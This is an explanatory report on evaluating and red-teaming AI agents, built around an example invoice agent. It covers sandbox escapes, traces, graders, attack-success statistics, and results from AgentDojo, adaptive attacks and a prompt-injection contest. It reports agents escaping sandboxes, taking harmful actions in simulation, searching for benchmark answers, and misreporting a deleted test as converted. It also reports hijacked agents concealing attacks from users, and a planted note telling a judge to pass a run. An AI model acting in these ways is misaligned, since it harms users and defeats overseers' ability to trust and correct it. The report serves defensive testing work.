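A simulated world is the safest of these options, but its results can be hard to interpret. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic based on its incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved similarly about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the results imply for the real world.

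In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's evaluation in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were not real people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar results. These findings give evaluators a reason to take attacks in a simulation seriously even when the model says that nothing in it is real. They do not help with the opposite problem, a model that behaves well because it has recognised a test.

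It makes sense to start with a closed environment and open only what a particular question requires. Realism and security rarely conflict in tests of the invoice agent, because a realistic test needs untidy emails and accurate payment rules but not the internet. If testers want to know whether the agent would follow a link in an invoice, they can host a fake website inside the sandbox. Realism and security conflict much more when the test is meant to measure hacking ability.

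### Is sandboxing enough?

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) after the summer's incidents. He describes his role as mostly refereeing other people's arguments. He begins with OpenAI's record, which he finds unimpressive. Staff saw a warning sign in late May and did nothing. When the company repaired the affected system in July, it left a publicly known flaw unpatched. In September, it paused training runs of its latest internal model after an agent reached an outside chatbot. Green suspects that the known incidents may be only a small part of the total, because outside investigators keep finding traces of agents on public websites.

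This record can support the view that good sandboxing would be enough, since many of the failures came from ordinary mistakes that security teams know how to prevent, such as ignoring a warning, putting off a repair or connecting the wrong network. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

A sandbox also has the advantage of not depending on the model's good behaviour, which developers cannot yet guarantee. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, but after a fuller investigation it concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. It could not find a single root cause in their training, and its pre-release checks had not revealed how serious the problem was. AISI (2026) insists that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

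The case against relying on sandboxes is that they must withstand attackers who keep improving. In April, a model became the first to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved a much harder network, which AISI had given stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Breaking into a simulated network is different from breaking out of a sandbox, but the two draw on similar skills, so a sandbox that was strong enough in spring may not be strong enough by winter.

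The security of a sandbox also depends on the people who run it. OpenAI has far more security expertise than most companies, yet its agents escaped. Anthropic therefore treats secure infrastructure as one layer of defence among several and wants its models to behave well when the other layers fail.

How much a team can rely on its sandbox therefore depends on what it is testing. The invoice agent has few ways to attack its surroundings, so a well-checked sandbox is probably enough to contain it during tests. Teams testing a model with strong hacking skills and its safeguards turned off should plan for the sandbox to fail. They should keep valuable systems out of the model's reach and make sure someone would notice an escape within minutes.

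## Tracing and grading what an agent did

A trace is the ordered record of one agent run: its inputs, the model's outputs, the tool calls, their results and any changes they made to other systems. Evaluators often call it a transcript. If a draft in the sandbox has the wrong account number, the trace can help testers work out whether the number came from an attacker's email, a misread scan or the agent making it up.

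Companies already record what their software does in logs, metrics and alerts. An application log lists separate events, such as "payment service rejected a request at 09:14", often mixed with events from unrelated work. A metric is a number measured over many events, such as the share of drafts that the payment service rejects each day. An alert is a message that a system sends when a measurement crosses a limit, such as ten rejections in an hour. Testers could learn from any of these that the invoice agent has a problem, but they need a trace to connect a rejected draft with the email that led to it.

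Traces can also change what a test score means. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025) reports on 21,730 agent runs across nine benchmarks. The researchers used language models to search the logs and found previously unreported behaviour. Some agents had looked for the benchmark online instead of solving the task, and some had misused credit cards while booking flights.

A score can also make an agent look worse than it is. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) investigated why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 11.4 percentage points lower than the older GPT-5 Codex on a set of command-line tasks. The traces showed that the newer model ran out of time in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for the older one, and that the instructions never mentioned a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one scored 7 points higher.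 That comparison excludes the slowest tasks, which the newer model might have failed even with more time, but it suggests that speed explains part of the original gap.

### Spans

Engineers usually build a trace out of spans. A span records a single operation, such as a model call or a database query, with a name, a start and end time, and a set of labelled fields. Every span except the first links to its parent, the operation that started it, so the spans form a tree. In the invoice agent's trace, the whole run is at the top, and the model calls and tool calls are its children. If the payment tool checks an account number, that check is a child of the tool call.

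OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes standard names for spans and fields so that different monitoring products can read the same trace. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the operation names `invoke_agent` for an agent run, `chat` for a call to a chat model and `execute_tool` for a tool call. Fields record the agent's version, the conversation the span belongs to, the model's settings and the number of tokens used. Separate fields record the model the harness requested and the model that responded, because a provider may answer a request for "gpt-4" with a particular dated version.

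A trace can follow these conventions and still be a poor security record. The fields for messages, standing instructions and tool descriptions are optional, and developers have to switch them on. OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data, which is a good reason for caution. But if a team keeps the defaults, its trace of an attack could show the sequence of events without the text of the hostile email.

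The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. One release renamed the field `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`. A program that searched new traces for the old name would find nothing, and someone could mistake the empty result for a sign that the agent did nothing wrong. According to TrueFoundry, another vendor, the conventions have since moved to their own repository, where they still have "Development" status.

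Software can catch some of these gaps. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes an experiment in which a team of AI agents writes the code that produces the traces. The agents use a tool called Weaver to check the output against the conventions, and engineers review the result.

### What a security trace must hold

A trace that is good enough for finding slow database queries may be useless for investigating an attack. For security testing, it should contain:

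- the versions of the model, harness, standing instructions, tools and filters, so that someone can repeat the run;
- every input and its origin, such as an outside sender, an employee or the order database;
- the full arguments of each tool call, including the account number and amount;
- the permissions the agent had at the time, and each decision by a filter, rule or human approver;
- the result that each tool returned, including errors;
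- any change in the systems the agent can affect.

OpenTelemetry's listed fields for an agent run don't cover the agent's permissions or whether a message came from a stranger, so teams will probably have to add these themselves. The harness should record an email's origin when it fetches the message, because afterwards the text becomes part of one long prompt. If the harness later summarises that prompt, the trace should keep both the original and the summary, since a hostile sentence may survive in the summary without any sign of who wrote it.

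Changes of state need to be recorded separately from tool replies because a reply can be wrong. For example, a payment service might store a draft and then time out before confirming it. The agent would see an error, and someone reading a trace that contained only that error would think nothing had happened.

### One hostile email, step by step

Suppose testers send the invoice agent the false bank notice in its sandbox. In this simplified trace, the supplier's real account number ends in 2208 and the attacker's ends in 9046.

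| Span | Parent | Operation | What the harness recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Agent run | Agent version 2.3, with permission to read emails, query orders and create drafts |
| 2 | 1 | Model call | The model requests new emails |
| 3 | 1 | Tool call: read emails | One email from an outside sender, with an invoice and a notice giving account 9046 |
| 4 | 3 | Email filter | No hidden instructions found, so the email goes through |
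| 5 | 1 | Model call | The model requests the matching purchase order |
| 6 | 1 | Tool call: query orders | The order matches, and the account on file is 2208 |
| 7 | 1 | Model call | The model requests a draft payment to account 9046 |
| 8 | 1 | Tool call: create draft | The payment tool returns an error |
| 9 | 8 | Account-number rule | Rejected because 9046 is not on file; no draft stored |
| 10 | 1 | Model call | Final message: "This supplier has changed banks. Please update its record so that I can pay the invoice." |

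An investigator can start from the rejected draft and search backwards for the number 9046. It first appears in the email, so the agent neither invented it nor got it from the database. The first failure is in span 4, where the filter let the email through. The second is in span 7, where the model used the number from the email although it had just received the correct one. The account-number rule then rejected the request, so the payment system never stored a draft to 9046.

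The trace also shows that the attack could still succeed. In its final message, the agent repeats the fraudster's claim as fact and asks finance staff to change the supplier's record. If they did, the account-number rule would accept the next draft to 9046. The company now depends on the second person who is supposed to verify every change of bank details. One fix would be for ordinary code to write the message after a rejection, telling staff to phone the supplier on a number they already have.

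The links between spans show which operation started another, but not what text influenced a decision. For example, the parent of span 7 is the agent run, not the email. The matching account number is strong evidence that the email caused the bad request, and the testers can check this by running the same invoice several times without the notice. If the agent then uses 2208 every time, the notice almost certainly caused the bad request. The trace still doesn't show why the model trusted the email over the database.

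### Four kinds of grader

A grader is the rule, program, model or person that decides whether a run passed. An end-state check inspects the sandbox after the run, for instance by searching for drafts that would pay an account not on file. Rules over tool calls check the agent's steps, for example that it looked up an order before creating a draft. A model judge reads the trace and applies written criteria, and a human reviewer can do the same with knowledge of the business. Any of these graders can wrongly pass or fail a run.

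| Grader | A false pass | A false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| End-state check | The agent creates no bad draft but urges staff to change the supplier's record | A bad draft left over from an earlier run counts against this one |
| Rule over tool calls | The agent looks up the order, as the rule requires, and then ignores the account number it finds | The agent looks up all the morning's orders in one query, so the rule finds no separate lookup before a draft |
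| Model judge | The agent writes that it has "verified the new details", and the judge believes it | The agent quotes the fraudulent number in a warning to staff, and the judge treats this as following the attacker |
| Human review | After forty tidy traces, the reviewer misses two swapped digits | The reviewer does not know that a supplier has a second verified account |

Checks written in code cost little to run and are repeatable, and an attacker cannot change their results with persuasive text. They should cover everything code can test, such as whether a draft has the right account number. A model or a person still has to judge whether the agent's final message would mislead its reader. A model can do this for every run, with people reviewing the cases where the graders disagree and a random sample of the rest.

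A grader should never rely on the agent's own account of its work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a real session in which a programming agent had to convert a set of tests. The agent reported them as converted, with a tick beside the claim, although it had deleted one that it could not get to work. A grader that read only this summary would have passed the run, but comparing the files before and after would have revealed the missing test.

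### The international joint testing exercise

In July 2025, the international network of government AI institutes now known as NAAIMES published the results of a joint exercise in testing agents. The participants were more interested in how to test agents than in how particular models performed. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the exercise's two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on cyber security.

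Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks, which used about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools. Two models acted as agents in nine languages, and two others judged them. People from the participating countries then reviewed the judges' decisions. One judge disagreed with the human reviewers in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. In most languages the judges were more lenient than the reviewers because the judges missed nuances and inconsistencies.

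The participants concluded that model judges could give a rough indication but could not reliably replace people. Newer models may well do better. Leniency is a particular concern in a security test, though, because wrongly passing an agent can let a dangerous one through, which is worse than a reviewer spending some time on a false alarm.

AISI reports that an agent's reasoning can reveal unsafe behaviour even when the outcome is harmless. The participants also found that categories of failure should not overlap, and that human reviewers need more labels than "pass" and "fail". If reviewers also note faulty logic and invented facts, testers can tell an unsafe agent from a merely incompetent one.

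Even in the best combinations of model and risk, the agents passed only about 60–70% of tasks, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise that tested chatbots in conversation. The models and topics differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives companies a reason not to treat a chatbot's safety results as evidence about an agent.

The UK led the cyber security strand, which tested two open-source models. The models had run into bugs in the virtual machines on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. These tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the bugs may have lowered the scores. In a security test, the same kind of fault can make an agent look better than it is. If the simulated payment service crashes whenever the invoice agent tries to pay an attacker, an end-state check will record a pass because there is no bad draft. Testers should therefore read a sample of passes as well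 as failures.

Test settings, such as token limits, can also affect results. When the participants doubled an agent's token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million per task, the agent solved almost no additional tasks, but they warned that this might not hold for more capable models. In mid-2026 AISI reported that raising such limits did change the capability it measured, so a limit that was high enough for last year's model may be too low for a newer one.

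### Checking a judge against people

Before relying on a model judge, a team needs to know how often the judge is wrong. At least two people should independently label a sample of traces, using the same written criteria as the judge and without seeing its decisions. If they often disagree, the criteria are probably unclear, and the team should rewrite them before attributing errors to the judge. The team can then use part of the sample to improve the judge's instructions and keep the rest to measure how often the final version is wrong.

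Overall agreement can be a misleading measure. Suppose that people label 200 of the invoice agent's traces and find 20 unsafe. The judge flags 14 of those 20, and also flags 9 of the 180 safe ones:

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say unsafe | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| People say safe | 9 | 171 | 180 |

The judge agrees with people on 185 of the 200 traces (92.5%), but a judge that passed every trace would score 90%, because only 20 of them were unsafe. This judge missed 6 of those 20, or 30%. With so few unsafe examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 12% and 54%. The team should report the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately, and add unsafe traces to the sample to estimate the miss rate more precisely.

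Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* can search agent transcripts for fixed patterns or review them with a language model, and can compare the results with human-labelled examples. The team should repeat this comparison whenever it changes the judge's model or instructions. It should also repeat it when the agent changes, because a judge that detects one model's mistakes may miss another's.

Human reviewers also make mistakes, so their labels are not a perfect standard. Where a question can be answered with code, the team should use the result to check both the judge and the reviewers.

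Checking a judge takes effort, but organisations that run many tests can hardly avoid using one. CAISI considered it infeasible to search every transcript by hand for signs that models had cheated in its evaluations, so it built a system that uses language models to review the transcripts.

### Scoring usefulness and security together

An agent that refuses every invoice will never pay a fraudster, and a weak agent may be unable to pay one. Both would score well if testers measured only security, so Zhu and Yang recommend that organisations choosing a model consider its usefulness and risk together.

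For the invoice agent, testers could run 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 under attack. In each attacked scenario, the mailbox contains a hostile email and a genuine invoice. The agent succeeds fully only if it handles the genuine invoice correctly and does nothing the attacker wants. These invented results show how four agents might compare:

| Agent | Ordinary scenarios handled correctly | Attacked scenarios with no harmful action | Attacked scenarios with no harmful action and the genuine invoice handled correctly |
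|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Often fails to read invoices | 40 | 95 | 38 |
| Capable but trusting | 96 | 70 | 66 |
| Capable and careful | 88 | 97 | 84 |

The agent that refuses everything ranks first on security alone, while the trusting agent ranks first on ordinary work alone, even though it does something harmful in 30 of the 100 attacked scenarios. The careful agent is well ahead in the last column, which matches common sense.

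But the combined score in the last column should not replace the other columns. An agent that scores 84 might have harmed the company in 3 of the remaining 16 scenarios or in all of them. A company that handles payments would care a great deal about the difference, so it should first decide how much harm it can accept, then compare the usefulness of the agents that stay within that limit.

The scores also depend on what counts as handling an invoice correctly, so each scenario needs its own expected outcome. If an invoice has no purchase order, the agent should leave it for finance staff with an explanation. A grader that required a draft every time would penalise an agent for doing this, and developers who trained or adjusted the agent to improve its score would make it more reckless.

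### Reading long transcripts with Transect

A person can read the trace of one invoice in a few minutes, but longer evaluations can produce hundreds of pages from several agents working at once. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris et al., 2026) presents an open-source tool that AISI developed, with support from Meridian Labs, to help reviewers navigate such records.

Transect first arranges a run on a timeline, with one turn for each output from the main agent. Programs called scanners then add information to the timeline. Structural scanners extract recorded facts, such as the number of tokens used or when the harness condensed the prompt, without using a model. Judged scanners use language models to label what the agent was doing, using categories the evaluators define beforehand. In the resulting interactive report, each label links to the part of the transcript it describes, so a reviewer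 can check it.

Pilditch and colleagues tried Transect on a run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to research a machine-learning problem and write a paper. The agent started 79 sub-agents and received 57 messages from a human operator, and the run generated almost 13 million tokens. The timeline showed that the agent first spent a long stretch mostly sorting out permissions and tools, then went through cycles of testing and later of writing and review. The judge labelled only two of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis.

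That last result could mean that the agent rarely came up with ideas, or that the judge missed ideas that appeared alongside other work, because it gave each output only one label. Pilditch and colleagues treat the missing labels as weak evidence and say that Transect cannot be used to tell which explanation is right. The judge also labelled each output five times, and all five labels matched for about 82% of outputs. It was therefore fairly consistent, but it could still have made the same mistake all five times. Pilditch and colleagues did not compare the labels with human ones, so the case study demonstrates what the tool can do but does not establish how accurate it is.

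For security teams, the most useful part of the case study may be how it traces information between agents. A custom structural scanner matched each file that one agent wrote with the agents that later read it, and found 922 such connections. If the company splits the invoice agent in two, testers could use the same method to see whether a false claim of approval passed from the agent that reads emails to the agent that prepares drafts. They would still have to check the second agent's actions, because it could read the claim without acting on it. The method can also miss exchanges. For example, the scanner in the case study did not cover direct messages between agents.

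### Private data, tampering and unwritten reasoning

A complete trace of the invoice agent contains supplier emails, prices and bank details, so it is a target for the same thieves the tests are meant to stop. This matters less in the sandbox, where the suppliers are fictional. Once the agent is running in shadow mode or in deployment, the company should limit who can read the traces and delete them when it no longer needs them.

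It is better to replace each account number with a code calculated using a secret key than to remove it. Removing the numbers would protect the suppliers but prevent a grader from telling a correct draft from a fraudulent one. The same account number always produces the same code, so a program can still compare the draft with the supplier's record. A code calculated without a secret key would offer little protection, because a UK account number has only eight digits and a computer can quickly try every possibility.

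Traces also need protection from the agent. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, written for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Rein (2026) says that agents in recent incidents left plenty of evidence in their logs and reasoning. Current models still seem fairly bad at hiding what they have done, but Rein argues that companies should prepare for models that are better at it by treating the systems that record agents as critical to security.

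Like other logs, traces should be stored where the agent cannot alter them. AISI's *Extensions*, part of the documentation for Inspect, describes how Inspect can save its logs to remote storage and how an organisation can prevent it from starting unless particular logging code is installed. Remote storage protects the logs only if the agent cannot obtain credentials for it.

Even an unaltered trace can contain hostile text. Rein advises treating everything an agent produces as untrusted input when the agent may be an adversary. The emails it reads should be treated the same way. An attacker who plants a note telling the invoice agent to change an account number could add an instruction for the judge to record a pass. Testers should include such notes in their scenarios, give the judge no tools, and let a code-based check of the account number overrule the judge's verdict.

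Testers should not rely on the model's written reasoning alone, because a model can act on something it never writes down. If the invoice agent's reasoning mentions the false bank notice, that is a useful clue to why it chose the wrong account. But the run should fail even if the reasoning looks innocent, because the account number in the tool call is wrong.

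## What red-team results prove and what they do not

A successful attack proves more than a failed one. If a tester's email gets the invoice agent to draft a payment to the wrong account, and the draft is actually in the payment system, this version of the agent has a weakness, however many later attacks fail. If 300 emails fail, the testers have seen how the agent handled those emails, but they have not shown that every email would fail.

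*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) argues that the most a test can do for a defence is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Such a result can still be valuable, depending on how many attacks the testers tried, how they chose them and how much effort they made.

Red teams often summarise their results as an attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. The rate means little unless the testers also state who the attacker was, what they attacked and what they counted as success.

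### One attempt or fifty

Suppose testers send the invoice agent one hostile email in each of several hundred scenarios, and 2% of the emails succeed. The company wants to know what would happen if a fraudster kept trying, but it cannot work that out from the 2% figure alone.

If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

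If *p* is 0.02, at least one of 50 attempts will succeed about 64% of the time. But the agent might have a consistent weakness in 2% of scenarios, such as those with a scanned attachment, and resist the attack every time in the others. Repeating the attack in the same scenario would then reveal nothing new. Or 10% of scenarios might be vulnerable, with the attack working in 20% of attempts on those.

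| How the weakness is spread | Scenarios broken after 1 attempt each | After 10 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario has a 2% chance per attempt | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| A tenth of scenarios have a 20% chance per attempt | 2% | 9% | 10% |
| The attack always works in 2% of scenarios and never in the rest | 2% | 2% | 2% |

A test with one attempt per scenario cannot distinguish these agents, although they need different remedies. In the last case, the team should find out what the vulnerable scenarios have in common and fix it. In the first case, there may be no common weakness to find, so the company would do better to limit how often an outsider can try, or to rely on the account-number rule.

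Real agents tend to fall between the extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. Attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The first nine retries therefore helped the attacker almost as much as independent attempts would have, but later ones helped much less, probably because some scenarios were far harder than others.

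*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models this by giving each harmful request its own chance of success, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. If an attacker picks a new request at random each time, only the average chance matters, and the simple formula applies. If the attacker keeps trying the same request, the spread matters too, because a request with a very low chance of success may fail every time. A fraudster targeting the invoice agent is closer to the first case if any payment from any supplier's account will do, and closer to the second if they want one large payment.

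### What 300 failures show

When every attack fails, the testers can still estimate how high the true success rate might be. If the rate were *p*, the chance of seeing 300 failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When every attempt fails, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failed attempts with no successes. People who test computer chips face the same problem, and *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* (2025) uses a closely related method to bound the chance of an attack when every observed attempt has failed.

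A bound of 1% still leaves room for substantial risk. If the true rate were 1% and the attempts were independent, a fraudster who sent 69 emails would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. A published success rate of 0% also needs an upper bound. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in a web browser succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. That is impressive, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of those the model will encounter, the true share of vulnerable ones could be as high as 2.3%.

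The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent, but red-team attempts often are not. Suppose the 300 emails were ten false bank notices, each sent 30 times, and the agent treated each notice the same way every time. The testers would have only ten independent results, and the upper bound would be 26%. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on programming agents, warns that related attempts and uneven cases both weaken confidence intervals.

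Even with 300 independent emails, the bound covers only emails like the ones the testers sampled. A real attacker notices which emails nearly work, such as one that leads the agent to ask finance about new bank details, and builds on those instead of drawing emails at random. *Cortex* therefore counts an adaptive attacker's whole chain of attempts as one trial with a fixed budget. If an automated attacker revises its email 300 times in pursuit of one payment and fails, the testers have one failed trial, which provides almost no statistical evidence about other attackers or other payments. That trial may still be more informative than 300 unrelated emails because the attacker tried much harder, but no formula can convert that effort into a percentage.

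### AgentDojo and the tests of January 2025

The history of the AgentDojo benchmark shows how much an adaptive attacker can change a result. Researchers at ETH Zurich released it in 2024 to test how well agents resist indirect prompt injection. It simulates office work, banking, travel booking and the messaging service Slack. In each scenario the agent has a legitimate task, such as summarising unread emails, and encounters hostile text where a stranger could plausibly have put it. Ordinary code then checks whether, for instance, money has moved in the simulated environment.

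The first version of the AgentDojo benchmark had 97 legitimate tasks and 629 security tests, and *AgentDojo* (2024) acknowledges that its attacks were relatively simple. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 combinations of legitimate and malicious tasks, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). AgentDojo also gives the agent each malicious task as an ordinary user request, to identify agents that resist an attack only because they cannot do the task.

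In January 2025, the US institute now called CAISI published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which reports AgentDojo tests of an agent built on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models at the time. The strongest of the benchmark's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AISI then organised a red-teaming exercise against the same model, and the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

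The red team developed its attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and tested them on others it had set aside. This matters because an attack can work on the tasks used to develop it without working more generally. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an outsider might not need to know much about a company's systems to attack its agent.

The agent did not change between the two measurements. The 11% came from testing it against attacks devised before the model existed, which its developers may have had the chance to protect it against, but a fraudster could devise new ones.

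CAISI also examined five malicious tasks separately. The average success rate was 57%, but the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom for them. The agent ran a malicious program far more often than it stole large amounts of data. An average for the invoice agent could similarly combine a misspelt payment reference with a payment to a thief, so testers should report each forbidden outcome separately.

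When the institute tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. It would have risen to almost 100% if every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, but some attacks failed on certain tasks in all 25 attempts.

The model is more than two years old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The lesson about old and new attacks remains more relevant.

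### Defences that passed fixed tests

Researchers use "adaptive" in two senses, which *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names separately. A *defence-adaptive* attacker knows how the defence works and plans around it, like a former employee who knows about the account-number rule and therefore sends a false notice to the staff who maintain supplier records. An *iterative-adaptive* attacker tries something, watches the result and revises, like a stranger who sends a slightly different invoice each week and studies the replies. The most dangerous attackers combine knowledge of the defence with repeated attempts.

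Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attackers of this kind. Some protected against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection. In their original evaluations, which usually used a fixed set of attacks or a generic automated attacker, most had attack success rates near zero. The researchers chose whichever method seemed most likely to work against each defence. Their automated methods included reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes, and a search that kept and modified the most promising attacks. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

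Adaptive attacks bypassed most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against this defence as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive search.

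Filters did little better. The researchers tested four models that screen text for injections, and their search got past three of them in more than 90% of cases and the fourth in 71%. Many of the successful messages looked like routine office notes, so a filter could not block them without also blocking a lot of legitimate mail.

Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker. The MELON defence runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. A search-based attack beat MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95% of the time when they did.

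These results show that a low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks is very weak evidence of how a defence will perform against a determined attacker. They do not show that every defence is useless. Nasr and colleagues allowed their attackers a great deal of computing power and did not try to measure how much each attack cost. They sometimes gave the attacker a filter's confidence score, which an outsider would not normally see. They mostly tested one defence at a time, so the percentages do not estimate how often an attack would get through a company's full set of controls, although attacks also got past combinations of filters. They used different benchmarks for different defences and warn readers not to rank the defences by the results. None of the 12 defences was a fixed rule in a payment tool.

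People also still had an advantage over programs. On a subset of scenarios that both attempted, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one human participant succeeded in every case. This compares one program with many people, so it does not show that a typical person would beat the program. Still, a company should not treat an automated attacker's failure as conclusive.

### The 2026 competition

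The largest recent source of evidence on indirect prompt injection is the public contest that Gray Swan ran with AISI, CAISI and several AI developers. Participants successfully attacked all 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8,648 of the 271,588 attempts by 464 participants succeeded.

The contest had 41 scenarios, in which agents used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Participants controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email or a comment in a file. To win, they usually had to get the agent to carry out a specified harmful action and then write a final message that gave the user no sign that anything was wrong. Ordinary code checked the action, and a language model judged the message.

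The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the same data, participants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 main scenarios (35%), and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The success rate per attempt is more useful to someone who expects occasional clumsy attacks, and the share of scenarios broken to someone who expects a patient attacker with a particular goal.

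The number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts throughout the contest, so there is no reason to think the participants had found most of the weaknesses by the end.

**Concealment** makes a successful attack harder for a person to catch. The official success rates count only attacks that the model's final message also conceals, so they are lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate, and its final message concealed the attack in about 53% of those cases. The more robust models took the harmful action in only 1–3% of attempts, but their messages still concealed it in about a quarter to a half of those cases. A model's resistance to hijacking is therefore a poor guide to whether it will reveal that it has been hijacked.

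**More capable models** were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Higher scores went with slightly fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.31), but with so few models this could easily be chance (*p* = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 had similar science scores, yet attackers succeeded against Gemini almost twice as often. Among Anthropic's models, the more capable ones did resist attacks better. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more than general ability, so a company that upgrades the model behind its invoice agent should test the agent again.

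Attacks transferred mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. After the contest, the researchers tried 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A test suite built from attacks on a weak model can therefore make a stronger model look almost invulnerable. A criminal who has beaten a strong model may also be able to use the same attack on many others.

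In the reruns, attacks also sometimes failed on the same model they had succeeded against before, though on the more robust models at least half worked again. Each attack in the contest got only one try against a given model, so the totals include lucky successes and omit attacks that would have worked on a second try.

Dziemian and colleagues go too far in describing their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single hostile message. The rates average the attempts of novices and experts, and a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate share of the successes. Participants did have several advantages over real attackers. They could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to provoke, and the organisers had asked for the developers' extra filters to be turned off. But an expert who concentrated on one agent could do considerably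 better than the average, even without some of those advantages.

### When a larger collection of attacks teaches less

Developers often run an automated red team against a model, save all the attacks that work and train the model to resist them. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, November 2026) reports on a study in which a larger collection of attacks often did not produce a more secure agent.

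*PIPETTE* (He et al.) compared two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both learned to write prompt injections against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282.

The researchers then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection, using reinforcement learning, and tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three kinds of attack that neither copy had seen. They scored each copy by the attack that worked best against it. The copy trained on PISmith's larger collection was hijacked in 47.5% of tasks, and the other copy in 27.5%.

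The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model and a second training method. The larger collection produced the more vulnerable agent in three of the four comparisons. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The largest gap, 47.5% against 27.5%, is 19 tasks against 11 out of 40, which chance could have produced, and in each of the other three comparisons the agents were only one or two tasks apart. Zorz notes that the researchers chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them, so the percentages are not typical rates. The study gives good reason to doubt that more attacks necessarily make an agent better, though it does not establish that they make it worse.

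He and colleagues think repetition is the main explanation. An automated attacker earns a reward for each success, so once it finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can keep earning rewards without finding another. Both tools had some protection against this repetition, but it only measured differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers had found that their tool could satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of these variations may learn to resist only that one trick.

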